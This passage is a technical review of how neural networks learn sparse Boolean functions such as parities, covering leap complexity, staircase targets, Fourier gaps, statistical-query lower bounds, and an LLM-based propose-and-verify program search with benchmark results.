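
This is consistent with the measurements on digits and film reviews, where many features correlate with the label and partial improvements are easy to find. But those measurements could not easily have revealed the problem, because Mingard and colleagues discarded runs in which SGD failed to fit the training set within a set number of steps. They also compared probabilities only for functions that SGD had found, or that SGD and the sampler had both found, which leaves out any function that only the sampler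 would reach.

The path argument is also incomplete, as its supporters acknowledge, because nobody knows how many real tasks resemble parity. If human reasoning includes long chains of steps that give no useful partial results, a language model that learns to imitate it may have to find a roundabout, less efficient method through easier intermediate tasks. But much of what people can identify in human thinking is highly parallel and may not have this structure. Supporters also accept that treating SGD as a Bayesian sampler is often reasonable for simple parts of a network, or for training that stays close to one solution.

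Proponents of the volume explanation have also softened their claim. Mingard and colleagues (2025) address why large networks generalise at all, but leave open why some generalise better than others. They suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

### A learner that searches for programs

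If the trouble with parity is the way gradient descent searches, a learner that searched directly for short programs should do better. In theory it needs few examples. Suppose the target has a program of L characters from an alphabet of size A. A learner that tries all programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits m examples has, with probability 1 − δ, an error of at most

(L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m.

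For a program of 100 characters from an alphabet of 128, about 10,000 examples bring this down to 5%. But there are more than 10²¹⁰ strings of that length, so nobody can try them all.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, replaced the exhaustive search with proposals from a pretrained large language model (LLM). They contrast this with a lower bound for SGD on k-sparse parity. In their model of SGD, each step updates one weight and uses d bits of each example's slope. To reach an error of at most 25% with probability 5/6, training needs a number of fresh examples at least proportional to

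√(n choose k) / 2ᵈ.

For parities of ten bits out of 100, the bound is about 16,000 examples at 8 bits of precision and only 64 at 16 bits, ignoring the constant, so it is weak at ordinary precision. It also does not cover standard SGD, which computes the slopes for all its weights from the same examples and can in principle extract much more from them, as the previous section showed.

The experiments are more informative. In each task the researchers drew 200 labelled examples, gave an LLM 100 of them, and asked for a concise Python function that explained the labels. They collected up to five proposals, tested each one on the other 100 examples without giving the LLM the scores, and kept the one with the fewest errors. They call this method LLM-PV, for "propose and verify".

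For comparison, they trained transformers with one to two billion weights from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones of the same size. They also tried in-context learning, in which an LLM sees the labelled examples in its prompt and directly predicts the label of a new input. The table gives test accuracy in percent for inputs of length 100. The first two rows show the best of three models for each task, and the other rows show methods that use OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, with or without tools that let it run code.

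| Method | Full parity | Parity of first half | Random 3 bits | Random 10 bits | Palindrome | Prime number | Prime after adding 47 | Parity of SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 52.2 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 51.2 |
| In-context, no tools | 82 | 66 | 47 | 47 | 79 | 55 | 47 | 44 |
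| In-context, tools | 99 | 88 | 75 | 79 | 91 | 62 | 56 | 46 |
| LLM-PV, no tools | 100 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| LLM-PV, tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 50.1 |

Learning from 200 examples is hard for gradient training, so the researchers also trained a smaller transformer, with 75 million weights, on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity. It labelled the training set perfectly but got only 50.7% of new inputs right. Even with inputs of length 20, it got only 53.9% right. Changing the learning rate or batch size did not help one of the larger models on this task when it was trained on 200 examples.

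The palindrome results fit the earlier point that networks miss some short rules. At the best learning rate tried, a transformer trained from scratch reached only 72.4% accuracy at length 20 and was at chance at length 100. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, reached 83.6% at length 100 from the same number of examples, so the data did contain usable clues.

LLM-PV's success may come partly from rules that the LLM already knew. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking solved only the full parity, the most familiar rule, and did no better than chance on the parity of the first half. It seems to have solved the full parity by recognising it. Recognition cannot fully explain LLM-PV's success on the random ten-bit parity, because there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten bits and the LLM could not have seen the right one in advance.

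A record of the LLM's reasoning on that task shows that it treated the examples as linear equations modulo 2 and solved them. This is a textbook method for learning a parity, so the LLM had guessed that the rule was one. A hundred random equations in a hundred unknowns leave, on average, only one wrong candidate, and the remaining examples can eliminate it. The general guarantee for short programs gives no assurance at 200 examples, so this result depends on the much narrower assumption that the target is a parity. The LLM got both that assumption and the method from its pretraining.

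Some results do suggest a wider search. One task applied a cellular automaton, which replaces each bit with a fixed function of itself and its two neighbours, and then took the parity of the new string. LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools scored 100%. According to the record, the LLM tried simple parities and then linear equations. When these failed, it tested features such as the number of places where a 0 follows a 1, until it found a combination that fitted. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, also with tools, scored only 52.9% on this task. Adding 47 before testing for primality, which makes a familiar rule slightly unfamiliar, lowered accuracy from 100% to 80.6%. Five wordings of the prompt gave between 77.9% and 86.7%.

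In the last task, the label was the parity of the output of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. A Python program for this takes only a few lines, because the standard library includes SHA-256. A single correct proposal would have passed the check, but no version of LLM-PV did better than chance. The labels look random, so the LLM would have had to guess the program with no clues from the data.

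## Functions learned one step at a time (from 2021)

Description length does not separate the functions that gradient training finds from those it misses. For targets that depend on only a few bits, a better guide is whether the target contains small terms that lead up to its large ones. Compare two functions of n bits:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The sum and the parity depend on the same three bits, have the same degree, and take one line of code each. Yet theory predicts that an ordinary network needs about n steps of SGD to learn the sum and about n² to learn the parity. The sum is not Boolean, since its values are ±1 and ±3, but a network can predict numbers as well as bits.

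### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied targets like the sum, in which a chain of smaller terms leads up to each large one. They proved that a form of gradient training learns such targets in polynomial time. The proof needed sparsely connected layers and coordinate descent, an unusual training rule that changes only selected weights at each step. In experiments, more standard residual networks trained with SGD also learned these targets.

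A single chain turned out to be more than necessary. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, asked only that one can list the terms so that each adds at most one bit that no earlier term contains. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, although it has no terms of two or three bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then gave a number to targets that break this rule. Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the sets on which the target has nonzero Fourier coefficients. Its leap is

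min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|,

where the backslash removes the positions that earlier sets contain. A merged staircase is a target whose leap is at most 1.

For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the order {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} adds one position each time, so the leap is 1. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has one set, which adds three positions at once, so its leap is 3. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, starting with {1} means the other set adds three positions, while starting with the larger set adds four at once, so the leap is the smaller number, 3. For longer lists, taking the set that adds the fewest new positions at each stage always gives the smallest possible leap, so there is no need to try every order.

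### Why one learned term reveals the next

The sum shows what happens inside a network. Take one hidden unit that contributes uφ(w·x) to the output, where φ is a smooth curve such as a sigmoid. For small values of s, the slope of φ is

φ′(s) = c₁ + c₂s + ½c₃s² + …,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are its first three derivatives at zero. Suppose the weights w start at zero and the network's output is still close to zero. Under the squared loss, gradient descent then moves wᵢ at a speed of u times the average of y·φ′(w·x)·xᵢ. Let t be the number of steps times the step size.

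1. The average of yx₁ is 1, because the target contains the term x₁. The weight w₁ therefore grows at a steady speed of uc₁, and reaches about uc₁t.
2. The average of yx₂ is 0, so w₂ cannot start by itself. But once w₁ is nonzero, the term c₂s contains c₂w₁x₁, and the average of yx₁x₂ is 1. So w₂ grows at a speed of uc₂w₁, and reaches about ½u²c₁c₂t².
3. The weight w₃ needs the average of yx₁x₂x₃, which enters through the product of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ in s². Its speed is uc₃w₁w₂, and it reaches about ⅛u⁴c₁²c₂c₃t⁴.

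If u and the three constants are all 1, then at t = 0.1 the weights are 0.1, 0.005 and about 0.00001. The proof in *The merged-staircase property* tracks these leading powers of t for staircases of any fixed length.

The weight on an irrelevant bit, say x₄, stays at zero. The target does not contain x₄, so the average is zero unless s contains x₄, and s contains it only in the product w₄x₄, which is zero while w₄ is zero. At the start, the gradient measures the correlation of y with single bits. Once a unit has nonzero weights on bits 1 and 2, its gradient also measures the correlation of y with x₁x₂xᵢ for every i. With n = 100, there are then 98 candidates for the third bit, compared with 161,700 possible sets of three bits.

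For the parity x₁x₂x₃, the speed of w₁ is uc₃w₂w₃, and the other two weights follow the same rule with the indices swapped. If all three start at zero, none of them ever moves. Real networks start with random weights of size about 1/√n, so the initial speed is about 1/n. For a parity on k bits, the initial speed is about n^(−(k−1)/2).

By Parseval's theorem, each unlearned term with coefficient 1 adds 1 to the mean squared error, so the error for the sum starts at 3 and falls to 0 as the network fits the three terms in quick succession. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on this target with n = 50, the weights settled on the right three bits in fewer than 5,000 steps, without a visible plateau. Plateaus become prominent when the leap is larger and n grows.

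### How long a leap takes

A weight that must grow together with k − 1 others grows faster as they all get larger. Suppose k = 3 and all three weights equal α. Then α grows at a speed proportional to α², so 1/α falls at a constant rate. If n = 100, the weights start at 0.1, and 1/α has to fall from 10 to 1 for them to reach their full size of 1. Growing from 0.1 to 0.2 takes more than half of the total time, while growing from 0.5 to 1 takes only the last ninth. The loss hardly changes for most of this time. Once the weights are large, only a linear problem remains for the output layer, and the loss drops quickly.

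*SGD learning on neural networks* gives two requirements that determine the number of steps, T, when training uses one fresh example per step. Let η be the effective step size.

1. The steady push must be strong enough. When a weight grows at a speed of α^(k−1) from 1/√n, it reaches full size only if ηT is about n^(k/2−1).
2. The noise must stay small. Individual examples push each weight in random directions, which adds up to about η√T. This must not exceed the starting weight, 1/√n.

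Dividing the first quantity by the second gives √T = n^((k−1)/2), so T is about nᵏ⁻¹. The same requirements give n steps for k = 1 and also for k = 2, up to logarithmic factors, so a leap of 2 takes little longer than a leap of 1. When a target has several terms, the largest leap determines the predicted number of steps, n^max(leap − 1, 1). Each step takes about n operations per hidden unit, so the total time has one more factor of n.

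The table compares this with linear methods, which fix their features in advance and train only the output weights, as Minsky and Papert's perceptrons did. These methods need at least about n^degree examples or features, no matter how many intermediate terms the target has.

| Target | Leap | Steps of SGD | With n = 100 | Linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 100 | n³ |
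| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 10,000 | n³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | n² | 10,000 | n⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 | n⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10 billion | n⁶ |

Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ to a parity on six bits reduces the prediction by a factor of a million. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a target that depends on 14 of 100 bits, with terms on the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, and the loss plateaued before each drop. The waits were roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, as predicted. The prediction fit less well in *The merged-staircase property*, where a network with 100 input bits was trained on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. A leap of 3 predicts n², but the network left its plateau after about n^2.7 examples, or 250,000. Because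 the experiment used only one value of n, it cannot show whether the exponent is wrong or the constant is large.

### What is proved

The 2023 paper conjectures that n^max(leap − 1, 1) training steps are both necessary and sufficient to learn the target, apart from logarithmic factors and some exceptional choices of coefficients. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth whose random starting weights favour no direction, trained on the squared loss with a fresh example at each step. The inputs are uniform bits or independent Gaussians, and the target depends on a fixed number of them as n grows.

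The case of leap 1 is the best understood. Abbe and colleagues studied a wide network with one hidden layer in the mean-field scaling, where the output is an average over the hidden units and each step moves the weights only slightly. They proved that as n grows, training on all n bits comes to resemble training on only the relevant bits, with the weights on those bits starting at exactly zero. If the leap is 2 or more, some of these weights stay at zero, whatever the activation function or learning rate. So with a number of examples proportional to n, such a network can learn only targets that are merged staircases.

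The converse holds for almost all coefficients, but under more artificial conditions. In the proof, the hidden layer is trained first, then the output layer. The activation function is (1 + s)^L near zero, where L = 2^(8P) for a target on P bits, so L is about 17 million for three bits. For simple staircases like the sum, any sufficiently smooth activation function with nonzero derivatives at zero works.

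The exceptions come from symmetry. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₃x₄, exchanging bits 1 and 2 with bits 3 and 4 leaves the target unchanged. The weights on bits 1 and 3 stay equal throughout training, as do those on bits 2 and 4, and the network therefore gives x₁x₂ and x₁x₄ the same coefficient. The target contains x₁x₂ but not x₁x₄, so the error never reaches zero.

For larger leaps, the theorems in *SGD learning on neural networks* cover only Gaussian inputs. The targets are products such as x₁x₂…xₖ, or nested sums of products in which every leap is at least 2. In the proof, the two layers are trained separately, and the size of the hidden weights is capped because they would otherwise keep growing while the output layer is held fixed. About nᵏ⁻¹ steps then suffice to learn a product of k inputs. The theorems also establish the plateau, since a network with few hidden units cannot fit the target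 at all, whatever its output weights, if training of the hidden layer stops a logarithmic factor earlier.

Methods that use correlational queries need at least on the order of n^leap attempts to learn targets on uniform bits. This lower bound matches the conjectured total time, although such bounds do not strictly apply to SGD on single examples.

Gaussian inputs have no preferred axes, so one must take the largest leap over all rotations of the coordinates. For example, the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 2, although it looks like a merged staircase in the original coordinates. In the rotated coordinates a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it is √2a + ½a² − ½b². Flipping the sign of b doesn't change the target, so a weight on b that starts at zero stays at zero.

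Later work has removed some of the assumptions. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, trained both layers together with ordinary SGD. The inputs are Gaussian and the label is the sign of −x₁x₂, a function with leap 2. They proved that about n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, as the conjecture predicts. Their bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√(log log n), which is still about 0.6 when n is a million. The errors come from inputs close to the boundary between the two labels. With high probability, the trained network correctly classifies any given input at a fixed distance from the boundary.

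All these results assume independent inputs, but the pixels of an image are not independent. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) analyses inputs that fall into a fixed number of clusters. In the simplest case, every input in a cluster is a noisy copy of one hidden bit, and the label is some function of the hidden bits. A network whose layers are trained separately can then learn any such function, including a parity of the hidden bits, from a number of examples that grows only as the square of log n. With independent inputs, a random hidden unit starts with a weight of only about 1/√n on each relevant bit. In a cluster, the random weights on the many copies add up to a weight on the hidden bit that does not shrink as n grows, so training does not need a long search.

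### Majority and other functions of a few bits

Majority has a nonzero coefficient on each bit it depends on, so its leap is 1, even though its degree equals the number of those bits.

The same is true of most Boolean functions. Of the 256 functions of three bits, 214 have leap 1 and 38 have leap 2. One function with leap 2 returns +1 if x₃ = +1 and x₁x₂ otherwise. The remaining four are x₁x₂x₃ and its negation, which have leap 3, and the two constants, which have leap 0.

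High leaps become rarer as the number of bits grows, because they require many coefficients to be zero. A function has a leap above 1 only if there is a group of relevant bits such that no term contains exactly one of them. A random function of ten bits has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of having such a group. Parity on k bits is the extreme case, with a leap of k.

Majority is also symmetric, which makes it one of the awkward cases. On three bits it has the same four terms as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, apart from the size and sign of the coefficients. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on that sum in simulations, the weights on the three bits stayed equal and the error stopped falling before it reached zero. Changing two of the coefficients from 1 to 0.99 and 1.01 let the network learn the function completely. This matters little when majority is treated as a yes-or-no question,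 because the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ already gives the right answer.

Leap measures only how hard it is to find the relevant bits. When there are many of them, fitting the function can be hard even after they are found. *SGD learning on neural networks* gives the example of a target on P bits equal to x₁ + 2x₂ + … + Px_P plus a parity of some of those bits. The target has leap 1 because the linear terms reveal every bit, but the network must still compute the parity, which may take very long if P is large. A random function of many bits also has small coefficients, about 2^(−P/2), so the constants in the predicted times grow quickly with P.

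### Other losses and repeated batches

Averages can sometimes make a function easier to learn than its large leap suggests. Abbe and colleagues mention an algorithm by Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka that learns polynomials that depend on only a few directions of a Gaussian input. It needs about n examples, whatever the leap, because it is not limited to correlations between the label and functions of the input.

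A target on four bits shows what such correlations can miss:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The function has leap 3, and its output y is not correlated with any single bit or pair of bits. But y takes a different value for each number of bits that are on.

| Relevant bits that are on | Share of inputs | y | y³ | Sign of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 4 | 64 | +1 |
| 1 | 4/16 | −2 | −8 | −1 |
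| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 2 | 8 | +1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −64 | −1 |

The average of yx₁ is 0, but the average of y³x₁ is 6, and the average of x₁ times the sign of y is −1/8. By symmetry, the same holds for the other three relevant bits, while for the irrelevant bits all these averages are 0. A learner that first cubes the label, or keeps only its sign, can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time.

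Changing the loss has this effect. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on the label only through y itself. The slope of the absolute loss, |N(x) − y|, depends instead on the sign of y − N(x), which is the sign of y when the output is zero. On this target, a linear model that starts at zero has a slope of zero for every weight under the squared loss. Under the absolute loss, the slope has size 1/8 for the four relevant weights and is zero for the rest.

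*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) turned this into a general comparison. The learner can query approximate gradients of a chosen loss on any model, the inputs are independent, and the target depends on a fixed number of them. With the squared loss, this learner needs as many queries as one restricted to correlational queries, while with the absolute loss it does as well as one with unrestricted statistical queries. The number of queries is still a power of n, with the exponent given by a leap, but a set of bits now counts as visible if any function of the label correlates with it.

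Using the same batch twice gives a similar benefit without a change of loss. Suppose the first step uses a batch of b examples. It adds to the weights w of a hidden unit a small multiple of yx for each example, in proportion to η/b. The product of x with itself is n, so on an example from that batch the value of w·x shifts by an amount proportional to ηyn/b, besides the effects of the other examples. If b is proportional to n, this shift is some constant κ times y. The second gradient on the same example contains y times

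φ′(w·x + κy) = φ′(w·x) + κyφ″(w·x) + ½κ²y²φ‴(w·x) + …,

and therefore includes y² and y³. On a fresh example there is no such shift, because the earlier steps did not depend on its label.

Dandi and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect for Gaussian inputs in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. Two steps on the same batch were enough for the hidden weights to pick up relevant directions of many targets that are not staircases. Later in 2024, Lee, Oko and colleagues proved, in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, that an SGD-based method with repeated batches can learn any polynomial in one unknown direction of a Gaussian input. The method needs about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. One such polynomial is x₁³ − 3x₁, which has leap 3 under the definition for Gaussian inputs, because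 that definition counts repeated factors of the same input. Its square correlates with x₁² − 1, so squaring the label reduces the leap to 2.

None of this helps with parity on uniform bits, because its labels are always +1 or −1, so y² = 1 and y³ = y. As in the proof of the SQ lower bound, averages then depend on the label only through its correlations with functions of the input. The absolute loss and the second step therefore depend on the same Fourier coefficients as before. This applies to every Boolean function, so the 38 functions of three bits with leap 2 still have leap 2 under any loss.

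Abbe and colleagues conjecture that repeated passes over a fixed training set would reduce the number of examples a network needs to about n^max(leap/2, 1). For a parity on six of 100 bits, that would be about a million examples instead of ten billion, although the exponent would still grow with the number of bits in the parity.

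## How networks find parities of a few bits (from 2022)

When k is only 2, 3 or 4, a power of n such as nᵏ⁻¹ is within reach of ordinary training. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, about 15.9 million sets of six, and about 126 trillion sets of 25. Networks can learn parities of a few bits, and researchers have worked out much of how they do it.

### Experiments on two to four bits

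*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports experiments that trained networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. The experiments combined 15 architectures with three kinds of random starting weights, three losses and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Some networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Others had a single hidden unit whose output zigzags or follows a sine wave. A third kind, the PolyNet, multiplies together k weighted sums of the inputs.

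For every combination, at least one of four learning rates succeeded in at least 5 of 25 runs, meaning that the network labelled 8,192 new examples perfectly within 100,000 steps. Transformers and networks with just k hidden units also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, and the exponent was larger on larger problems.

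With almost all the architectures, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The error fell steadily from the start only in networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that raise their weighted sums to the power k.

### The Fourier gap

Although the loss is flat at first, the first gradient contains information about S. Suppose n is odd and a single ReLU unit, [w·x]₊, is trained with the linear loss, starting with every weight equal to 1. The ReLU's slope, T(x), is 1 if most of the inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise. As in the proof by Shoshani and Shamir, gradient descent moves a relevant weight in proportion to T's Fourier coefficient on the other k − 1 bits of S, and an irrelevant weight in proportion to T's coefficient on the k + 1 bits consisting of S and that weight's own bit. Because the weights are equal, T's coefficient on a set depends only on the set's size.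 The relevant weights therefore all have the same gradient, and the irrelevant weights all have another.

A function has a Fourier gap at a set of bits S if its Fourier coefficients on the sets formed by removing one bit from S are all larger in absolute value than those on the sets formed by adding one bit to S. The gap is the smallest difference between an absolute value in the first group and one in the second.

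For example, the majority of five bits equals ⅜ times the sum of the single bits, minus ⅛ times the sum of all products of three bits, plus ⅜ times the product of all five. T is ½ plus half of this majority. If S = {1, 2}, the weights on bits 1 and 2 therefore move at a rate of 3/16, and the other three move at a rate of −1/16.

The table gives the same calculation for 51 bits. The last column shows how many examples the learner must average before the sampling noise is as small as the slope on a relevant weight. Reliably sorting all 51 weights into relevant and irrelevant takes several times as many examples.

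| Bits in S (k) | Candidate sets | Slope on relevant weights (size) | Slope on irrelevant weights (size) | Examples for noise to equal the relevant slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 249,900 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 18 million | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

In general, the gap for a majority is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding S takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

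This unit gives no signal if k is odd. Reversing every input switches T between 0 and 1, so T has no Fourier terms on any positive even number of bits. Adding a constant to the weighted sum can remove this symmetry. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, analysed a unit that has equal weights on all its inputs and applies the smooth function tanh instead of a ReLU. With a suitable added constant, a single gradient step on this one unit is enough to identify any k-bit parity, whether k is odd or even, provided the error in each slope is below a constant times n^(−(k−1)/2).

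The unit cannot compute the parity, however, so *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* includes a theorem about whole networks. These networks have ReLU units, starting weights of +1 and −1, and a number of hidden units that depends on k but not on n. For even k, SGD with batches of about nᵏ examples learns every parity of k bits. With batches this large, the relevant bits can be distinguished from the others after one step.

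The experiments worked under much looser conditions, including a batch size of one and Gaussian starting weights. Extending the proof to Gaussian weights would require a lower bound on the Fourier coefficients of randomly weighted majorities, and mathematicians know little about such bounds. The gaps the researchers measured in their networks were within a small constant factor of the gap for an ordinary majority. These gaps also tended to grow during training, which the theory does not explain.

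### Why the loss stays flat

The loss depends on how strongly the network's output correlates with the product of all k relevant bits. A unit whose weights on the relevant bits are slightly larger than its other weights still has almost no correlation with that product.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* works this out exactly for a simplified PolyNet. The inputs are split into k equal blocks with one relevant bit in each, and the network multiplies k weighted sums, one per block. Suppose all weights start at 1. Under the linear loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. The relevant weights all share the same value v, which grows at a rate of vᵏ⁻¹. The network can't do noticeably better than guessing until v is comparable to the combined effect of the irrelevant bits in a block, which is about the square root of the block's size.

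By a rough calculation with 1,000 bits in each block, v must reach about 11 for k = 3, or 15 for k = 4, before the error falls below 49%. Like the weights in a leap, v grows faster and faster, so about 90% of the training time has passed by then for k = 3, and more than 99% for k = 4. The loss therefore drops suddenly late in training, even though v has been growing smoothly all along.

To reveal this process in ordinary networks, the researchers measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training. While the weights have moved only a little, their total change is roughly a sum of many noisy estimates of the first gradient, so the noise partly cancels while the gradient's effect on the relevant weights accumulates. The measure shows gradual progress while the loss and accuracy are flat, and it distinguishes training on a parity from training on random labels.

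### Evidence against blind search

Several of the experimental results contradict the idea that SGD moves around at random until it happens to find S, although a random search would also produce a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss.

If training were a blind search that tested a random set of bits at each step, about 1% of runs, or 10,000 in a million, would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. But in histograms of a million runs, none finished near the start.

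Training time also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar times, whereas the length of a random search would depend mostly on later random choices. Neither the networks nor their starting weights contain any information that S is small, so a random search would face all 2⁵⁰ subsets of the 50 bits, about 10¹⁵, whatever the size of S. But the actual training times depended strongly on k, the number of bits in S.

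An exhaustive search would be much faster than SGD. A simple program can test all 15.9 million sets of six bits against the same forty examples in seconds, and would almost certainly find the right one. SGD adjusts all n weights of a unit in parallel instead of testing sets, and the weights on the relevant bits gradually grow larger than the others.

### Data, time, width and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turned the SQ lower bound for k-sparse parity into a trade-off between four resources. Suppose a network has r weights and trains for T steps, with a worst-case error of up to τ in each slope. If

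rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ (n choose k),

then for some parity on k bits, the weights throughout training are independent of S with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, so the left-hand side is roughly width times time times data, divided by the chance of success.

For three bits out of 50, the right-hand side is 9,800, which almost any training run exceeds. For ten bits out of 100, it is about 8.7 × 10¹². For at least one ten-bit parity, a network with 10,000 weights and an error of 0.01 has at most an even chance of making any progress within 43,000 steps. Doubling the number of weights halves that number. Repeating the training many times from new random weights can substitute for more weights or steps, because only one run has to succeed.

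Extra width helps because each hidden unit starts with different weights and therefore has a different Fourier gap. Units with a large gap can detect S from fewer examples, and a wider network is more likely to contain such units, which Edelman and colleagues compare to winning lottery tickets. The output weights of these units can then grow until they determine the network's answers.

To control the odds, they connected each hidden unit to only s randomly chosen inputs at the start. A unit with fewer inputs receives less noise, and the number of examples it needs falls in proportion to sᵏ⁻¹. But it is also less likely to be connected to all the relevant bits. The table shows both effects for 50 bits when s falls from 50 to 10, ignoring constant factors.

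| Bits in S (k) | Reduction in examples needed | Share of units connected to all of S |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 times | 1 in 163 |
| 6 | 3,125 times | 1 in 76,000 |

They also trained ordinary networks of many widths on fixed training sets of many sizes, running each combination 50 times. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. On 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, wide networks with few starting connections sometimes outperformed tuned random forests, a decision-tree method that usually does better than networks on such data.

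This seems to conflict with *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, where adding hidden units beyond a certain width hardly reduced the training time. But those networks received fresh examples at every step, so even an average unit would eventually get enough examples to learn. With a small fixed training set, an average unit may never get enough, so it matters much more whether the network contains a few lucky units.

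Singh and colleagues describe the trade-off between width and precision more exactly. They replace the random connections with planned groups of s inputs, chosen so that any k − 1 bits appear together in at least one group, and give each group its own hidden unit. A group can lack one relevant bit because the gradient includes a slope for every input, even one whose weight is zero. The network needs about (n/s)ᵏ⁻¹ hidden units, up to a logarithmic factor, and about sᵏ⁻¹ examples. For three bits out of 50, a single unit with 50 inputs needs about 2,500 examples, while a network of 25 units with ten inputs each needs about 100. The number of units times the number of examples is the same in both cases.

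Their lower bound shows that no arrangement does much better, but it is stated in terms of effective width, not the number of hidden units. Effective width is the number of dimensions needed to approximate all the units' outputs, so a thousand copies of one unit have an effective width of one. The two bounds match when all the starting weights are positive, but the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of n when the weights can have either sign. The results also assume a special rule for reading S from the gradients, which ordinary SGD does not use.

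### How many examples are enough?

A learner that uses only averages needs about nᵏ queries to find a k-sparse parity. Each example provides n slopes for every hidden unit, so with a fixed number of units, nᵏ queries correspond to about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. The proof in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* needs about nᵏ⁺¹ examples, n² times as many.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, closed this gap with sign SGD. This method uses only the sign of each slope, so every weight moves by the same amount. In their version, slopes below a threshold count as zero.

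Their hidden units compute (w·x)ᵏ, with starting weights of +1 and −1, and the loss is linear. The population slope for wᵢ is then the average of k(w·x)ᵏ⁻¹yxᵢ, up to sign. If bit i is irrelevant, yxᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The power (w·x)ᵏ⁻¹ contains only products of at most k − 1 bits, so the slope is exactly zero. For a relevant bit, the slope has size k!, which is 6 for k = 3.

The difficulty is the noise. With n = 50 and k = 3, the slope from a single example is typically about 260 in size, and it takes an average over about 1,850 examples to bring the noise down to 6. In general, this takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. With somewhat larger batches, the threshold removes the slopes on irrelevant weights, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes those weights. The relevant weights keep moving at full speed. Kou and colleagues proved that a number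 of steps proportional to k log n is enough.

The method matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but its design uses part of the answer, because choosing the power k requires knowing how many bits matter. Sign SGD itself is less artificial, since in some settings it behaves much like Adam, a standard optimiser for large models.

A more ordinary network can learn a parity of two bits. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied the XOR function, −x₁x₂, on n-bit inputs. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and minibatch SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. Glasgow proves that about n times a power of log n examples are enough. Kernel methods, which are linear methods with fixed features, need about n².

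Training has two phases. At first the network's output is close to zero, so the hidden units hardly affect each other. In many units, the part of the weights that helps to compute XOR grows exponentially. Once it is larger than the rest, the unit's output weight also grows, which makes the hidden weights grow even faster. Only a small fraction of the units need to reach this point, because they soon outgrow the others. Braun and Imaizumi found that with Gaussian inputs the units gather into four groups of nearly equal strength, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂.

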